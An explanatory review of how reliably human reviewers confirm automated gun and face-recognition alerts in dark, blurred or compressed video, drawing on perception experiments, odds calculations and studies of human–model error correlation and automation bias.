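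Mark Binskin, a former head of Australia's air force, gives the fullest public account in the Australian Government's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024). The aid vehicles had identification stickers on their roofs, but Israeli investigators found that the drone operators could not see the stickers at night. But Binskin writes that a local guard was clearly visible in the video earlier that evening, firing a weapon into the air from the top of an aid truck. Later, as people got into the aid vehicles, an operator thought one of the drivers was putting a gun inside. The military acknowledged the mistake the next morning, after studying the video. The object appears to have been a bag, according to military officials cited by Michigan Public (2024).

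Poor image quality explains only part of this error. Foreign officials who saw a five-minute clip at a briefing called it grainy, but Binskin later watched 90 minutes of unedited footage and confirmed that the operators had worked from better video. The brigade staff were already certain that the vehicles belonged to Hamas and had not received the details of the approved aid mission. Binskin thought confirmation bias had probably made the error worse. According to *Israeli commander shows no remorse for Gaza strikes* (Abushamala, 2026), Nochi Mendel, the dismissed officer who ordered the strikes, has said that the drone personnel confirmed there was an armed man before he gave his approval.

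Accounts differ on what the operators could see. Binskin does not name the type of camera or say whether he could make out the stickers himself. Ynet's *IDF admits to fatal missteps in misidentification of aid workers in Gaza* says the stickers were not visible because of "the lack of thermal imaging", but a thermal camera would normally make a printed logo harder to see. The day after the strike, Bellingcat's *Strike That Killed World Central Kitchen Workers Bears Hallmarks of Israeli Precision Strike* (2024) suggested that a roof logo had probably been visible from above, depending on the drone's optics.

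In August 2026 Israel's chief military prosecutor decided against a criminal investigation. The military acknowledged that several people at the warehouse had been wrongly identified as armed, according to Israel National News' *IDF releases findings in 5 major Gaza incidents* (2026). World Central Kitchen (2026) rejects the military's account, says the military had "full visual clarity" on clearly marked vehicles, and wants an independent inquiry.

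Binskin recommended markers that work by day and by night. The right night marker depends on the camera. An infrared lamp is easy to see through an image intensifier, but a marker for a thermal camera needs a surface that appears hotter or colder than its surroundings.

### Naming objects in dim and dark video

Darker, Gale and Blechko tested CCTV operators with concealed and unconcealed guns and concluded that they can detect firearms on video. Two American laboratory tests examined how well people tell a gun from other handheld objects as the light dims. *Video Quality Tests for Object Recognition Applications* (2010) describes the first, in which 37 people with experience in public safety watched short clips and named the object in each. The choices were a gun, an electroshock weapon, a two-way radio, a mug, a soda can, a flashlight and a mobile phone. In some clips the object stood on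 a pedestal, and in others a person walked past holding it in a natural way that did not reveal its use.

The researchers filmed outdoors in daylight and in an underground shooting range with a flashing police light bar. They shrank the high-definition video to 640 by 480 and 352 by 288 pixels and compressed each version to five bit rates. Viewers could not pause or replay the clips, and they had to choose one of the seven objects even if unsure. To correct for lucky guesses, the researchers subtracted a sixth of the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones.

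The second test used the same clips with 38 police, fire and ambulance staff, who could pause, rewind and replay as often as they liked. The US Department of Homeland Security, or DHS, published it in 2011. For objects filmed from the shorter distance, the main results were:

| Scene | Best accuracy, live test | Bit rate for 50% accuracy, live test | Bit rate for 50% accuracy, replay allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
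| Daylight, stationary | nearly 100% | 64 kbit/s | 64 kbit/s |
| Daylight, carried | 100% | 64 kbit/s | 64 kbit/s |
| Dim, stationary | about 90% | 64 kbit/s | 64 kbit/s |
| Dim, carried | about 90% | 128 kbit/s | 128 kbit/s |
| Dark, stationary | about 80% | 128 kbit/s | 256 kbit/s |
| Dark, carried | about 60% | 512 kbit/s | 512 kbit/s |

The bit rates are for the smaller format, and 64 kbit/s was the lowest rate tested. A corrected score of 60% means that viewers gave the right answer about 66% of the time, so even at the best setting these experienced viewers misnamed about one in three of the objects carried through the dark scene. When viewers could replay the footage, accuracy in that scene stayed below 50% at most settings.

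In the dim scene, accuracy for stationary objects levelled off at 256 kbit/s, and a sixfold increase in the bit rate brought no substantial improvement. Distance had a similar effect. Accuracy for a stationary object filmed from farther away in daylight could not reliably rise much above 90%.

Real surveillance video is often worse than the footage in this study. The researchers used a broadcast-quality camera and measured 2.2 lux in the dark scene, several times brighter than full moonlight, and 3.1 lux in the dim scene. Based on photon counts, that difference should change the signal-to-noise ratio by only about 16%, which seems too little to explain the drop in accuracy. The flashing lights may have made the readings a poor measure of the light on the objects.

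The scores also average over all the objects, so they do not show how often viewers mistook a phone for a gun. Mistaking a mug for a soda can counts as the same kind of error, although only the phone mistake would send the police to a school. As in the army tests, viewers chose from a complete list of possible answers, which a reviewer does not have.

Faces are unlikely to be easier to identify. Lookalikes often fooled volunteers even in sharp photographs, and noise or blur would remove some of the detail people rely on.

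### When faults combine

In the live test, darkness and movement together reduced accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. With the object near the camera, walking did not lower the best accuracy in daylight, while darkness alone lowered it by about 20 percentage points and the two together by about 40. A likely reason is that the same amount of blur leaves too little detail when the image is also noisy. If the camera also used longer exposures in the dark, the blur would have been worse.

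Compression adds to the problem because noise takes many bits to store. Noise changes unpredictably from frame to frame, and compression software cannot easily distinguish it from real detail. At a fixed bit rate, a noisy picture therefore leaves fewer bits for the object. This would explain why viewers needed eight times the bit rate in the dark as in daylight to reach 50% accuracy for a carried object. It may also explain why the smaller format gave better accuracy than the larger one in poor light. This result surprised the researchers, who had no definite explanation for it. Shrinking a picture averages neighbouring pixels, which reduces the noise and leaves less to compress.

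More controlled experiments show that the effect of combined faults is hard to predict. In *Combining image degradations in a recognition task*, Uttal, Baruch and Allen (1995) flashed aircraft silhouettes on a screen for a tenth of a second. They damaged the silhouettes by blurring them, averaging the brightness within square blocks, and scattering random dots over them. In each experiment, six to eight trained observers chose among 12 aircraft and could see undamaged pictures of them beside the screen.

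With blur alone, observers named nearly every aircraft at all four strengths. Once the researchers added dots, every increase in blur lowered accuracy. Increasing the dots from 10% to 20% of the picture lowered accuracy by roughly another 15 percentage points at each level of blur.

In 1973 Harmon and Julesz published a portrait of Abraham Lincoln reduced to coarse blocks, which became easier to recognise when blurred. They argued that the false edges of the blocks interfere with recognition and that blurring removes them. Uttal and colleagues found the same benefit for pictures of aircraft with medium and large blocks. When they also covered the pictures with dots, blurring generally made recognition worse.

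Smoothing away compression marks may therefore help a reviewer with a clean picture but hurt with a noisy one. The experiment didn't test smoothing software directly, because the researchers added the noise dots after the blur, whereas smoothing a surveillance image would also weaken the noise already in it. The benefit also depended on the task. In an earlier experiment, in which observers had to tell two silhouettes apart instead of naming one, blurring a blocky picture never helped.

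### Number plates

Reading a number plate is a stricter test than naming an object because one wrong character can identify a different car. Leszczuk, Stange and Ford (2011) report a European experiment in which 30 people without special expertise read plates in CCTV video of a car park. The experimenters compressed the clips to between 40 and 440 kbit/s. They chose this range to cover the point at which plates become unreadable, so the average accuracy applies to these clips and not to CCTV in general.

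The participants read the whole plate correctly in 526 of 960 answers (54.8%) and got 72% of the individual characters right. If the errors had fallen at random, they would have read a whole seven-character plate correctly only about 10% of the time. The errors must have been concentrated in certain answers, probably because some clips were clear and others were nearly unreadable.

In 64.1% of the answers, at most one character was wrong, so about 89 of the 434 wrong answers had a single wrong character. Such an answer still looks like a valid registration number. If software made the same mistake, a reviewer looking at the same blurred character would have little reason to object.

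### What video adds to a still

A video gives the viewer several samples of the same object. Noise differs from frame to frame, so averaging ten frames of a stationary object reduces the noise by a factor of about three. Human vision does some of this averaging, blending light over roughly a tenth of a second, or about three frames of ordinary video. A frozen frame therefore looks grainier than the running clip it came from. A moving object also shows different sides and falls on the pixels in slightly different positions, so one frame can show an edge that another misses.

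But the same movement causes blur. US Army observers did much better with videos of actors who walked around and turned than with stills, whereas viewers in the American object tests named stationary objects more easily than carried ones. These results are compatible because the Army study compared video with stills, while the object tests showed both stationary and carried objects in video. People walking past the camera also showed less of the object than actors who turned all the way round, and blur did more harm in the poor light. Valeton and Bijl found no overall effect of movement in thermal clips of vehicles at one to four kilometres. At such distances a moving vehicle crosses few pixels during an exposure, and a rigid vehicle on a straight course shows few new sides.

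The DHS researchers found very few significant differences in accuracy between their tests with and without replay. Replay helped with some of the most heavily compressed clips, but when darkness, distance or movement kept viewers from naming an object, pausing and rewinding gave no statistically significant advantage. The researchers suggested that people recognise such objects quickly and perhaps unconsciously, so deliberate effort adds little.

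At two bit rates, viewers did significantly worse on a stationary object in the dark when they could control the playback. The researchers wondered whether viewers had used the controls badly, but they also suspected an anomaly in the earlier test. Pausing may have contributed, because it removes the averaging across frames that makes a running clip look less noisy. A reviewer who receives only the frame that triggered an alert also lacks this averaging.

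## How much does a reviewer's agreement add to an alert?

A reviewer's confirmation makes an alert more likely to be true but doesn't prove it, because reviewers sometimes misread images that are dark, blurred or taken from far away. The size of the increase depends on how often the reviewer confirms true alerts and how often they confirm false alarms.

Suppose a detector sends a reviewer 1,000 gun alerts, of which 100 really show a gun, and the reviewer confirms 90 of those 100. If the reviewer also confirms 5% of the 900 false alarms, there are 45 wrong confirmations, and 90 of the 135 confirmed alerts (67%) show a gun. If the reviewer confirms 40% of the false alarms, there are 360 wrong confirmations, and only 90 of the 450 confirmed alerts (20%) show a gun.

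### The calculation in odds

Odds compare the number of true alerts with the number of false ones. With T true alerts and F false ones, the odds before review are T/F. A reviewer who confirms a share h of the true alerts and a share f of the false ones ends up with hT true and fF false alerts among the confirmed ones. The new odds are hT/fF, which is the same as T/F × h/f. In words:

odds after confirmation = odds before × (share of true alerts confirmed ÷ false-confirmation rate)

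In the example, the odds start at 1 to 9. If the false-confirmation rate is 5%, the reviewer's agreement multiplies them by 0.9/0.05, or 18, which gives 2 to 1. If the rate is 40%, the multiplier is only 2.25 and the odds become 1 to 4.

The multiplier is what the reviewer's agreement adds. A reviewer who confirms true and false alerts equally often has a multiplier of 1, and that reviewer's agreement adds nothing, however confident it sounds. This table gives the chance that a confirmed alert is true when the reviewer confirms 90% of the true ones:

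| Share of alerts that are true | 5% of false alarms confirmed | 20% confirmed | 40% confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 4% | 2% |
| 10% | 67% | 33% | 20% |
| 50% | 95% | 82% | 69% |

The false-confirmation rate usually matters more than the hit rate. If the reviewer who confirms 90% of true alerts and 40% of false alarms confirmed every true alert, the chance in the middle row would rise only from 20% to 22%. Halving the reviewer's false confirmations instead would raise it to 33%.

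The same rule applies to rejections, but their accuracy can make a reviewer seem more skilled than they are. The reviewer who confirms 40% of false alarms rejects 550 alerts, and only ten of them show a gun, so 98% of the rejections are right. That figure is high mostly because 90% of the alerts were false before anyone looked at them.

An average rate can also hide a large difference between good and poor images. Suppose half of the alerts come by day, when the reviewer confirms 5% of false alarms, and half at night, when they confirm 40%. Overall, 31% of confirmed alerts are true, but the figure is 67% by day and 20% at night, a difference that is lost if the log records only "confirmed".

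### Why a detector's false alarms are hard to reject

A rate of 5% measured on ordinary pictures is the wrong figure to put into the formula. A company might test its reviewers with pictures of people carrying everyday objects, but at work the reviewers see only pictures that the detector selected because something in them looked like a gun.

Suppose the test contains 1,000 pictures without a gun. In 950 of them the object is easy to tell from a gun, and in the other 50 it is a close lookalike, such as a dark phone held like a pistol.

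| Object | Pictures | Reviewer calls it a gun | Detector flags | Flagged pictures confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 950 | 3% | 4 | 0.1 |
| Lookalike | 50 | 43% | 45 | 19.4 |
| All | 1,000 | 5% | 49 | 19.5 |

The reviewer is wrong on 5% of all the pictures but on 40% of the flagged ones, with the same eyesight and care. A better detector that stopped flagging the four easy objects would produce fewer false alarms, but the reviewer's error rate on flagged pictures would rise slightly, because the reviewer would see only lookalikes and confirm 43% of them.

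The formula uses the chance that the reviewer says yes to a picture without a gun after the detector has already said yes to it. That chance equals the ordinary 5% only if the detector's mistakes on pictures without a gun are unrelated to the reviewer's, which statisticians call conditional independence.

Selection affects true alerts too. Detectors tend to find the guns that are easiest to see, so a reviewer probably confirms a larger share of flagged guns than of guns in general. But raising the confirmation rate for real guns from 90% to 100% increases the multiplier by only a ninth, while raising the rate for false alerts from 5% to 40% divides it by eight.

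### Review cannot recover a miss

If a detector flags 90 of every 100 guns and the reviewer confirms 90% of those, 81 guns lead to a confirmed alert (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81). The detector misses ten and the reviewer wrongly rejects nine. The multiplication does not assume that the detector's and reviewer's errors are independent, because the second 0.9 is the reviewer's rate on guns the detector has already flagged.

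A person who watched all the footage could find some of the ten guns the detector missed. If either the person or the detector could raise the alarm, and their misses were unrelated, together they would miss only one gun in 100. But there would be false alarms from both, and someone would have to watch every camera. A reviewer who sees only alerts can't find the guns the detector missed, and may dismiss some that it caught. If operators lower the detector's threshold to catch more guns, each alert is less likely to be real before review.

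### False matches from four face recognition algorithms

Edakoth and colleagues built their face experiment around the selection effect. They ran nearly nine million comparisons through four commercial algorithms, using passport-style images of 2,087 people. For each algorithm, they found the similarity scores that one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million pairs of different people (false pairs) would exceed, and used these four scores as the boundaries of three bands. They then took the three highest-scoring false pairs from each band. Each volunteer judged nine false pairs and three true ones from a single algorithm.

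With 67% of true pairs accepted, the rise in wrong acceptances from 8.5% in the loosest band to 21% in the strictest cut the multiplier from 7.9 to 3.2. If one alert in ten were true, a confirmed match would be right 47% of the time in the loosest band and 26% in the strictest. (The paper's discussion says that reviewers' detection of false matches fell by more than half. By its own results, detection fell from 91.5% to 79%, and it was the wrong acceptances that more than doubled.)

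A strict threshold is still much better overall. Suppose a system makes a million comparisons between different people and ten between images of the same person, and accepts all ten true matches. At the loosest threshold, it also accepts about 1,000 false matches. At the study's rates, reviewers would confirm about 88 of those and about seven true matches, so only 7% of the confirmed matches would be right. At a threshold that accepts one in 100,000 comparisons between different people, the system accepts ten false matches and reviewers confirm about two, so 76% of the confirmed matches would be right. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the stricter threshold, and the reviewers contribute less than they do at the loosest one.

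The volunteers rejected a third of the true pairs. This probably overstates the rejection rate for true matches in general, because the researchers chose the three lowest-scoring true pairs above the strictest threshold and counted "I am not sure" as a rejection. Even so, untrained reviewers could easily discard more true matches than the algorithms, which missed no more than 1% at any of the thresholds.

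The four algorithms were similarly accurate, but their false matches were not equally hard to reject. These are the results for the strictest band, with the two rates worked back from the published d′ and c:

| Algorithm | d′ | True pairs accepted | False pairs accepted | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.31 | 63% | 16% | 3.8 |
| B | 1.19 | 68% | 24% | 2.9 |
| C | 1.06 | 70% | 29% | 2.4 |
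| D | 1.44 | 68% | 17% | 4.1 |

Edakoth and colleagues sensibly conclude that buyers should test how well people catch an algorithm's errors, as well as how many errors it makes. But the ranking is weak evidence about the four products. Although about 200 people judged each algorithm's pairs, each algorithm had only three false pairs in each band, so one unusually similar pair of strangers could change the order.

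Reviewers can also make each confirmation stronger evidence by being stricter. The formulas predict that if the volunteers had moved c from 0.18 to 1, with the same sensitivity to the closest lookalikes, they would have accepted about 35% of true pairs and 5% of false ones. The multiplier would have doubled to 6.7, but they would have rejected nearly two-thirds of the true pairs.

Working conditions would change these rates. The volunteers had no time limit. They also did not see the algorithm's decision, which many reviewers do see and which can influence their answers. Three-quarters of the pairs were false matches, which may have encouraged the answer "different". Trained examiners would probably do better. Because all the photographs were clear, the experiment does not show how much worse people would do with poor ones.

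### People and older networks on noisy pictures

The gun example was based on the assumption that people and detectors tend to misidentify the same objects. Researchers can test this by giving people and detectors the same degraded pictures separately and comparing their mistakes.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, tested people and image-recognition networks on the same set of pictures, now called ImageNet-16H. They took 1,200 photographs of 16 kinds of object, including knives, bottles, cars and dogs, and added four levels of phase noise. Any picture can be built by adding together waves of light and dark, and phase noise shifts each wave by a random amount. This breaks up edges but keeps the overall contrast at each level of fineness the same. The 145 participants gave almost 29,000 answers, each with low, medium or high confidence.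 The researchers tested five networks, some of which they had trained further on noisy pictures.

Some pictures fooled at least five of the six people who saw them but at most one of the five networks, while others fooled at least four networks but none of the people. Steyvers and colleagues estimated how closely two observers' confidence in each label correlated, after accounting for the correct answer. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, compared with 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks.

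A simplified version of their model shows what this means for a second opinion. Let H be the strength of the person's evidence and M the strength of the network's, each measured as the gap between the scores for right and wrong labels in units of their random variation. If ρ is the correlation between the two, an ideal combination has the strength:

r = √[(H² + M² − 2ρHM) / (1 − ρ²)]

When both observers are equally strong, this becomes H × √[2/(1 + ρ)]. Adding a second observer raises the strength by 41% if their errors are unrelated. The increase is 23% at a correlation of 0.33, the researchers' typical figure for a person and a network across all their conditions, and 11% at 0.62, the figure for two people. At a correlation of 1, there is no increase.

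Under the formula, a person and a network together beat both two people and two networks only if their abilities are fairly close, because a much weaker partner adds too little even when its mistakes are different. With the correlations in the study, and 0.71 for two networks, the network's ability must be about 0.8 to 1.4 times the person's. If the person's and network's errors were unrelated, the range would widen to about 0.5 to 2.4 times.

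These results come from a formula that used both answers and the confidence in each, whereas most alert systems only let the reviewer confirm or reject an alert. At the highest noise level, a formula using only the two labels was right 64% of the time, and adding the person's confidence raised this to 69%.

Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, used a simpler rule that extends the odds calculation to many labels. They multiplied the network's probability for each label by the chance that a person would give the observed answer if that label were correct. This assumes that the person's answer and the network's output are independent once the true label is known, which the researchers thought unlikely to hold exactly. Even so, on one set of noisy pictures, the combination was wrong less than 7%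 of the time, compared with 10% for people alone and 11% for a network alone.

Kerrigan and colleagues described the dependence between people's labels and networks' labels as relatively weak, but it seemed to grow with noise. Their measure is zero if, among pictures with the same correct answer, a person's label doesn't help predict the network's. It was 0.03 to 0.04 for small, undistorted photographs and about 0.12 for the least noisy pictures in ImageNet-16H. At the highest noise level, it was 0.31 for one network and 0.36 for another. Part of the rise may be an artefact, because such estimates tend to be too high when wrong answers are spread over many labels. If the rise is real, a rule that assumes no dependence is least reliable on the noisiest pictures, where people most need help.

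More recent methods try to estimate the dependence instead of assuming there is none. *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers* (Kelly, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that estimates how a group of experts and a classifier tend to agree. It then selects the expert whose answer should reduce the remaining uncertainty most, which is rarely one who nearly always agrees with someone already consulted.

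### How newer vision models compare with people

The networks in the ImageNet-16H experiments used designs from the 2010s, and newer models are much better at classifying damaged pictures. In *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), 19 people and 58 vision models sorted distorted pictures into 16 classes, and the best models matched or beat the best people. The study used artificial distortions, such as mosaics, bent vertical lines and overlaid shapes, because the web pictures used to train models already include plenty of blur and noise.

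High accuracy did not make the models' mistakes more human. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency, which compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong about a picture with how often that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means that a person and a model fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means that their failures are unrelated. The measured κ ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older models.

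Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret κ for two equally accurate observers as the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other to produce the same agreement. Pictures that are hard for both observers have the same effect without any copying.

This makes it possible to estimate a false-confirmation rate. Suppose that a detector and a reviewer each mistake 5% of gunless pictures for guns. When the detector raises a false alarm, the reviewer repeats the mistake with probability κ and otherwise makes a mistake at the usual rate of 5%:

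false-confirmation rate = κ + (1 − κ) × 0.05

The result is 5% when κ is 0, 24% when κ is 0.2 and 43% when κ is 0.4. A κ of about 0.37 gives the 40% in the gun example. The range that Li and colleagues found therefore includes both useful and nearly useless reviewers.

The estimate is only an illustration, because κ was measured on a 16-way choice and counts two different wrong answers, such as "boat" and "bird", as a shared error. κ is also hard to interpret when one observer is far more accurate than the other. If a detector wrongly flagged only one gunless picture in 1,000 and the reviewer confirmed every one of those false alarms, κ could still be just 0.04. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes that as a model's accuracy approaches 100%, its error consistency with people has to approach zero. A low κ therefore doesn't guarantee that people will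 catch the few errors an excellent detector makes.

How much a reviewer's agreement adds also depends on how badly the picture is distorted. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an earlier data set of distorted pictures and grouped the distortions by how much they lowered human accuracy. It examined whether two observers failed on the same pictures and whether they gave the same wrong answer. The second question is more relevant to alerts, since a reviewer who confirms a false gun alert makes the same mistake as the detector.

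Under mild distortion, people often gave the same wrong answer as one another, and models gave it moderately often too. Xu and colleagues call such pictures "false leads", because the distortion hides the right answer and makes a particular wrong one look likely. Under heavier distortion the wrong answers varied more, and at the most extreme level people were only guessing. A slightly blurred phone may therefore be more likely to fool both the detector and the reviewer than a shapeless smudge. But a reviewer who is guessing confirms true and false alerts equally often, so their agreement adds nothing and the multiplier is 1.

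People shared more errors with one another than with almost any model. Under heavy blur, the mistakes of older convolutional networks had almost nothing in common with people's, while models trained on both images and text failed on many of the same images as people. Xu and colleagues tested early models of this kind, such as CLIP and BLIP, but not the large chat models that now accept images.

Klein and colleagues reanalysed the same human data, which typically came from four to six observers per distortion. They concluded that the overall gap between people and models is probably real, but found that many reported differences between models were not statistically significant, which makes the ranking of model types less certain.

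*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that human accuracy declines gradually as blur increases, while a standard model's drops sharply. At moderate blur, a reviewer could therefore reject many of the standard model's errors. The paper also reports that a model whose training imitated the development of human sight declined much as people do. Such a model should make fewer mistakes, but people may find more of the remaining ones convincing.

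Vision-language models can also give answers that depend little on the visible detail. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), three small models often kept the same answer through seven levels of blur, even when the outlines of objects had disappeared, instead of reporting that the picture was unreadable. On one set of questions, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8% at the strongest blur. *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026) found that CLIP referred to absent objects in street scenes more often under low light and motion blur. An invented gun in a blurred hand would be harder for a reviewer to rule out than an invented object in an empty part of the frame.

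These experiments show that people and models make some of the same errors, and that the proportion of shared errors varies with the model and the image damage. But no participants checked a current detector's false alarms in dark or blurred camera footage, so the results don't show how often reviewers would confirm false gun alerts.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People who combine two opinions often treat shared evidence as if it were independent, a mistake economists call correlation neglect. In the gun example, someone who uses the 5% rate from ordinary pictures makes this mistake. They multiply the odds by 18 instead of 2.25 and believe that a confirmed alert is true 67% of the time, when the right figure is 20%.

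*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who do not. One flag raises the chance of disease to 6.5%. If the doctor and the AI rely on separate evidence, a second flag raises it to 83.1%. If both have only looked at the same X-ray, the second flag may add almost nothing.

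Their model describes evidence as a collection of small clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Information has a precision, which is one divided by the variance of its errors. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τH that of the person's clues and τA that of the AI's. Someone who treats the AI's advice as fully independent then has an average squared error of:

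1/T + 2λτA/T², where T = τ₀ + τH + τA

The first term is the error the person expects. The second is the penalty for overlap.

Suppose that τ₀ and τH are both 1. Working alone, the person has an average error of 0.50. They then get advice from a fairly weak AI, with a precision of 0.5, that shares 90% of its clues with them. Ignoring the overlap, the person now expects an error of 0.40, but the actual error is 0.54. The advice makes them more confident and less accurate. Someone who allowed for the overlap correctly would have an error of just under 0.50, because the AI adds so little new information.

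In this model, weak advice always helps if less than half of it overlaps with what the person knows. Above one half, the AI does more good than harm only if it is precise enough. With the values in the example, the required precision is 2 × (2λ − 1), where λ is the overlap, or 1.6 at an overlap of 90%. If the overlap is above 75%, the person with the AI never does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Advice never harms people who weigh it correctly, so the harm comes entirely from counting the overlapping information twice.

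The model is about estimating a quantity, not making a yes-or-no decision. It also assumes that people neglect correlation completely, while real reviewers may neglect only part of it. Amin and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people counted repeated information as separate evidence, and a study of radiologists whose diagnoses became worse in some situations when they received AI predictions.

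A reviewer and a detector examining the same frame see the same pixels, so they could rely on much of the same information. But the low correlations on ImageNet-16H suggest that people and networks take partly different information from a picture. The reviewer may also know something that isn't in the frame, such as that a film crew is working in the building.

A more capable detector would not necessarily reduce the overlap. In Amin and colleagues' model, an AI that gathers more clues from the same kind of source picks up familiar and new ones in roughly constant proportions. The overlap changes when the source changes, for example if the detector also uses a second camera whose images the reviewer cannot see, or if the reviewer checks something the detector has no access to.

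## Does knowing the detector's verdict change what the reviewer sees?

Knowing a detector's verdict makes people more likely to agree with it, even when it is wrong. It is less clear whether they also see the image differently. A box around a dark shape could lead a reviewer to accept weaker evidence that it is a gun, or it could make the shape look more like one. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with clear photographs of faces.

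### Weaker evidence or a different impression

A reviewer who accepts weaker evidence has lowered the criterion (c), while sensitivity (d′) stays the same. If d′ is 1 and a "gun" label lowers c from 0.5 to −0.5, the reviewer confirms 84% of real guns instead of 50%, but the false-confirmation rate rises from 16% to 50%. Each confirmation then multiplies the odds that a gun is present by 1.7 instead of 3.2.

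Now suppose the label makes every phone and gun look more like a gun by one standard deviation. The reviewer requires as strong an impression as before, but more images now produce one. The two rates are again 84% and 50%, so d′ and c are also the same. These measures therefore cannot distinguish a lower standard from a general change in appearance, but d′ can show whether a label changes how well people tell guns from phones. It would rise if the label drew attention to the trigger guard, and fall if the label distracted people from the object.

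A rise in d′ is also hard to interpret when the labels are usually right, because someone who copied the verdicts of a system that is right 97.6% of the time, without looking at the images, would have a d′ of about 4. Researchers avoid this by assigning the labels at random.

### Pictures that start out blurred

An early wrong idea about a picture can make it harder to recognise later. In 1964 the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter projected eight colour slides that began out of focus and gradually became sharper (described in Rohrlich, Huang and colleagues, 2020, *Object Recognition's Garden Path*). Each slide started at one of three levels of blur and took 13, 35 or 122 seconds to reach a fixed final focus, still too blurred for most people to recognise the picture. Viewers who had started with more blur were less likely to name the picture at that point.

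Bruner and Potter thought that viewers form a hypothesis from a blurred image and keep it until something plainly contradicts it. If so, telling viewers that a guess is wrong should help. Snodgrass and Hirshman tried this in 1991 with fragmented drawings and found no significant difference. They suggested that the first view leaves wrong candidates active in the mind for a while. They found less delay when viewers did a simple sum between pictures, which supports this explanation.

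Rohrlich and colleagues favour a third explanation, in which the first view fixes how people divide the picture into objects and background. In an older study, viewers merged a black puppy with its shadow and guessed that the shape was a bull, a hog or a grand piano. A viewer who learns that the shape is not a bull still sees the puppy and its shadow as one large dark object.

Rohrlich and colleagues tested their explanation by giving 40 students line drawings of 30 objects at up to five levels of blur. Students named 79% of the objects when they saw only the clearest version, and fewer when they had seen blurrier versions first. Their next answer was right about as often after a wrong guess (44%) as after no guess (43%).

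In another experiment, the delay persisted when up to 105 seconds and several other pictures separated the views, which brief activation can't easily explain. The effect was weaker when the team built the drawings from coarse black squares, which give a less definite overall shape. Other psychologists hid parts of line drawings behind strips of paper and found that earlier views did not reduce accuracy. The effect may therefore be largely specific to blur.

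A reviewer who watches a distant figure walk towards the camera, or looks at a thumbnail before opening the full frame, sees a similar sequence. But the viewers in these experiments formed their wrong ideas from the pictures, so the results don't show whether a detector's label has the same effect.

### Words and expectations in noise

In Loftus and Harley's experiment, people recognised a celebrity's face in smaller or blurrier pictures if they had already read the celebrity's name. They may have perceived the face better, or they may have been more ready to type a familiar name.

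Lupyan and Ward (2013) found stronger evidence that words affect perception. They showed a picture of an object to one eye and flickering patterns to the other, which kept the picture out of awareness. People only had to say whether they saw any object. Hearing the right word first, such as "pumpkin", improved their performance, and hearing a wrong word made it worse. The words changed sensitivity (d′), which a general readiness to say yes would not do.

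Expectation can also lead people to report things that are not there. Gosselin and Schyns (2003) showed observers a long series of noise pictures and told them that half contained a letter S. None did, but the observers reported seeing it in many. When the researchers averaged the pictures in which observers reported an S and subtracted the average of the others, the result resembled an S, so the observers had evidently responded to chance patterns that looked a little like the letter. Because no picture contained a target, there was no hit rate, and the experiment could not show whether the observers saw an S or only said yes to a vague resemblance. A reviewer looking for a gun in a grainy night frame could make the same mistake.

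### An algorithm's verdict on two faces

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) analysed the answers of 343 volunteers who judged twelve difficult pairs of faces on a seven-point scale of certainty. Some volunteers saw no verdict. The others saw a random verdict, "same person" or "different people", beside each pair, and the researchers told them that it came from either a computer or a human.

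| Verdict beside the faces | True pairs accepted | False pairs accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The difference in c between the two verdicts was statistically clear, but the differences in d′ were not. The "same person" row applies to face recognition systems that send only matches for review. In that row, a reviewer's confirmation multiplies the odds that the faces match by 2.9, compared with 3.7 when people see no verdict.

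Volunteers followed verdicts from a human as readily as those from a computer, although 18% said they did not trust other people to identify someone and only 8% said they did not trust computers to do so. A reviewer's stated distrust of software may therefore not reliably predict how much the software influences them.

Howard and colleagues conclude that the verdicts affected people's decisions without distracting them from the faces, because distraction should have lowered d′. This is reasonable, although the experiment could have missed a small drop. But the verdicts could also have made all the faces look slightly more alike, or slightly less alike, without changing d′.

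Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, used labels that were usually right, as they would be at an automated passport gate. Each of their three experiments had 30 students, who compared a studio photograph with a smaller student ID photograph. Of the 210 pairs, 195 showed the same person. In the first two experiments, 60% of the labels were right, 20% were wrong and 20% read "unresolved". One group had instructions to ignore the labels, and the other had instructions to check each pair carefully because some labels were wrong. The table shows how often they were right:

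| Instruction | Pair | Right label | "Unresolved" | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | Same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels | Different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check the pair | Same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check the pair | Different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

The students could not fully ignore the labels. Those who had to check the pairs seem to have followed wrong labels even more, though the difference between the groups was not statistically clear. The checking group accepted 52% of the false pairs when the label wrongly read "same" and 31% when it read "unresolved".

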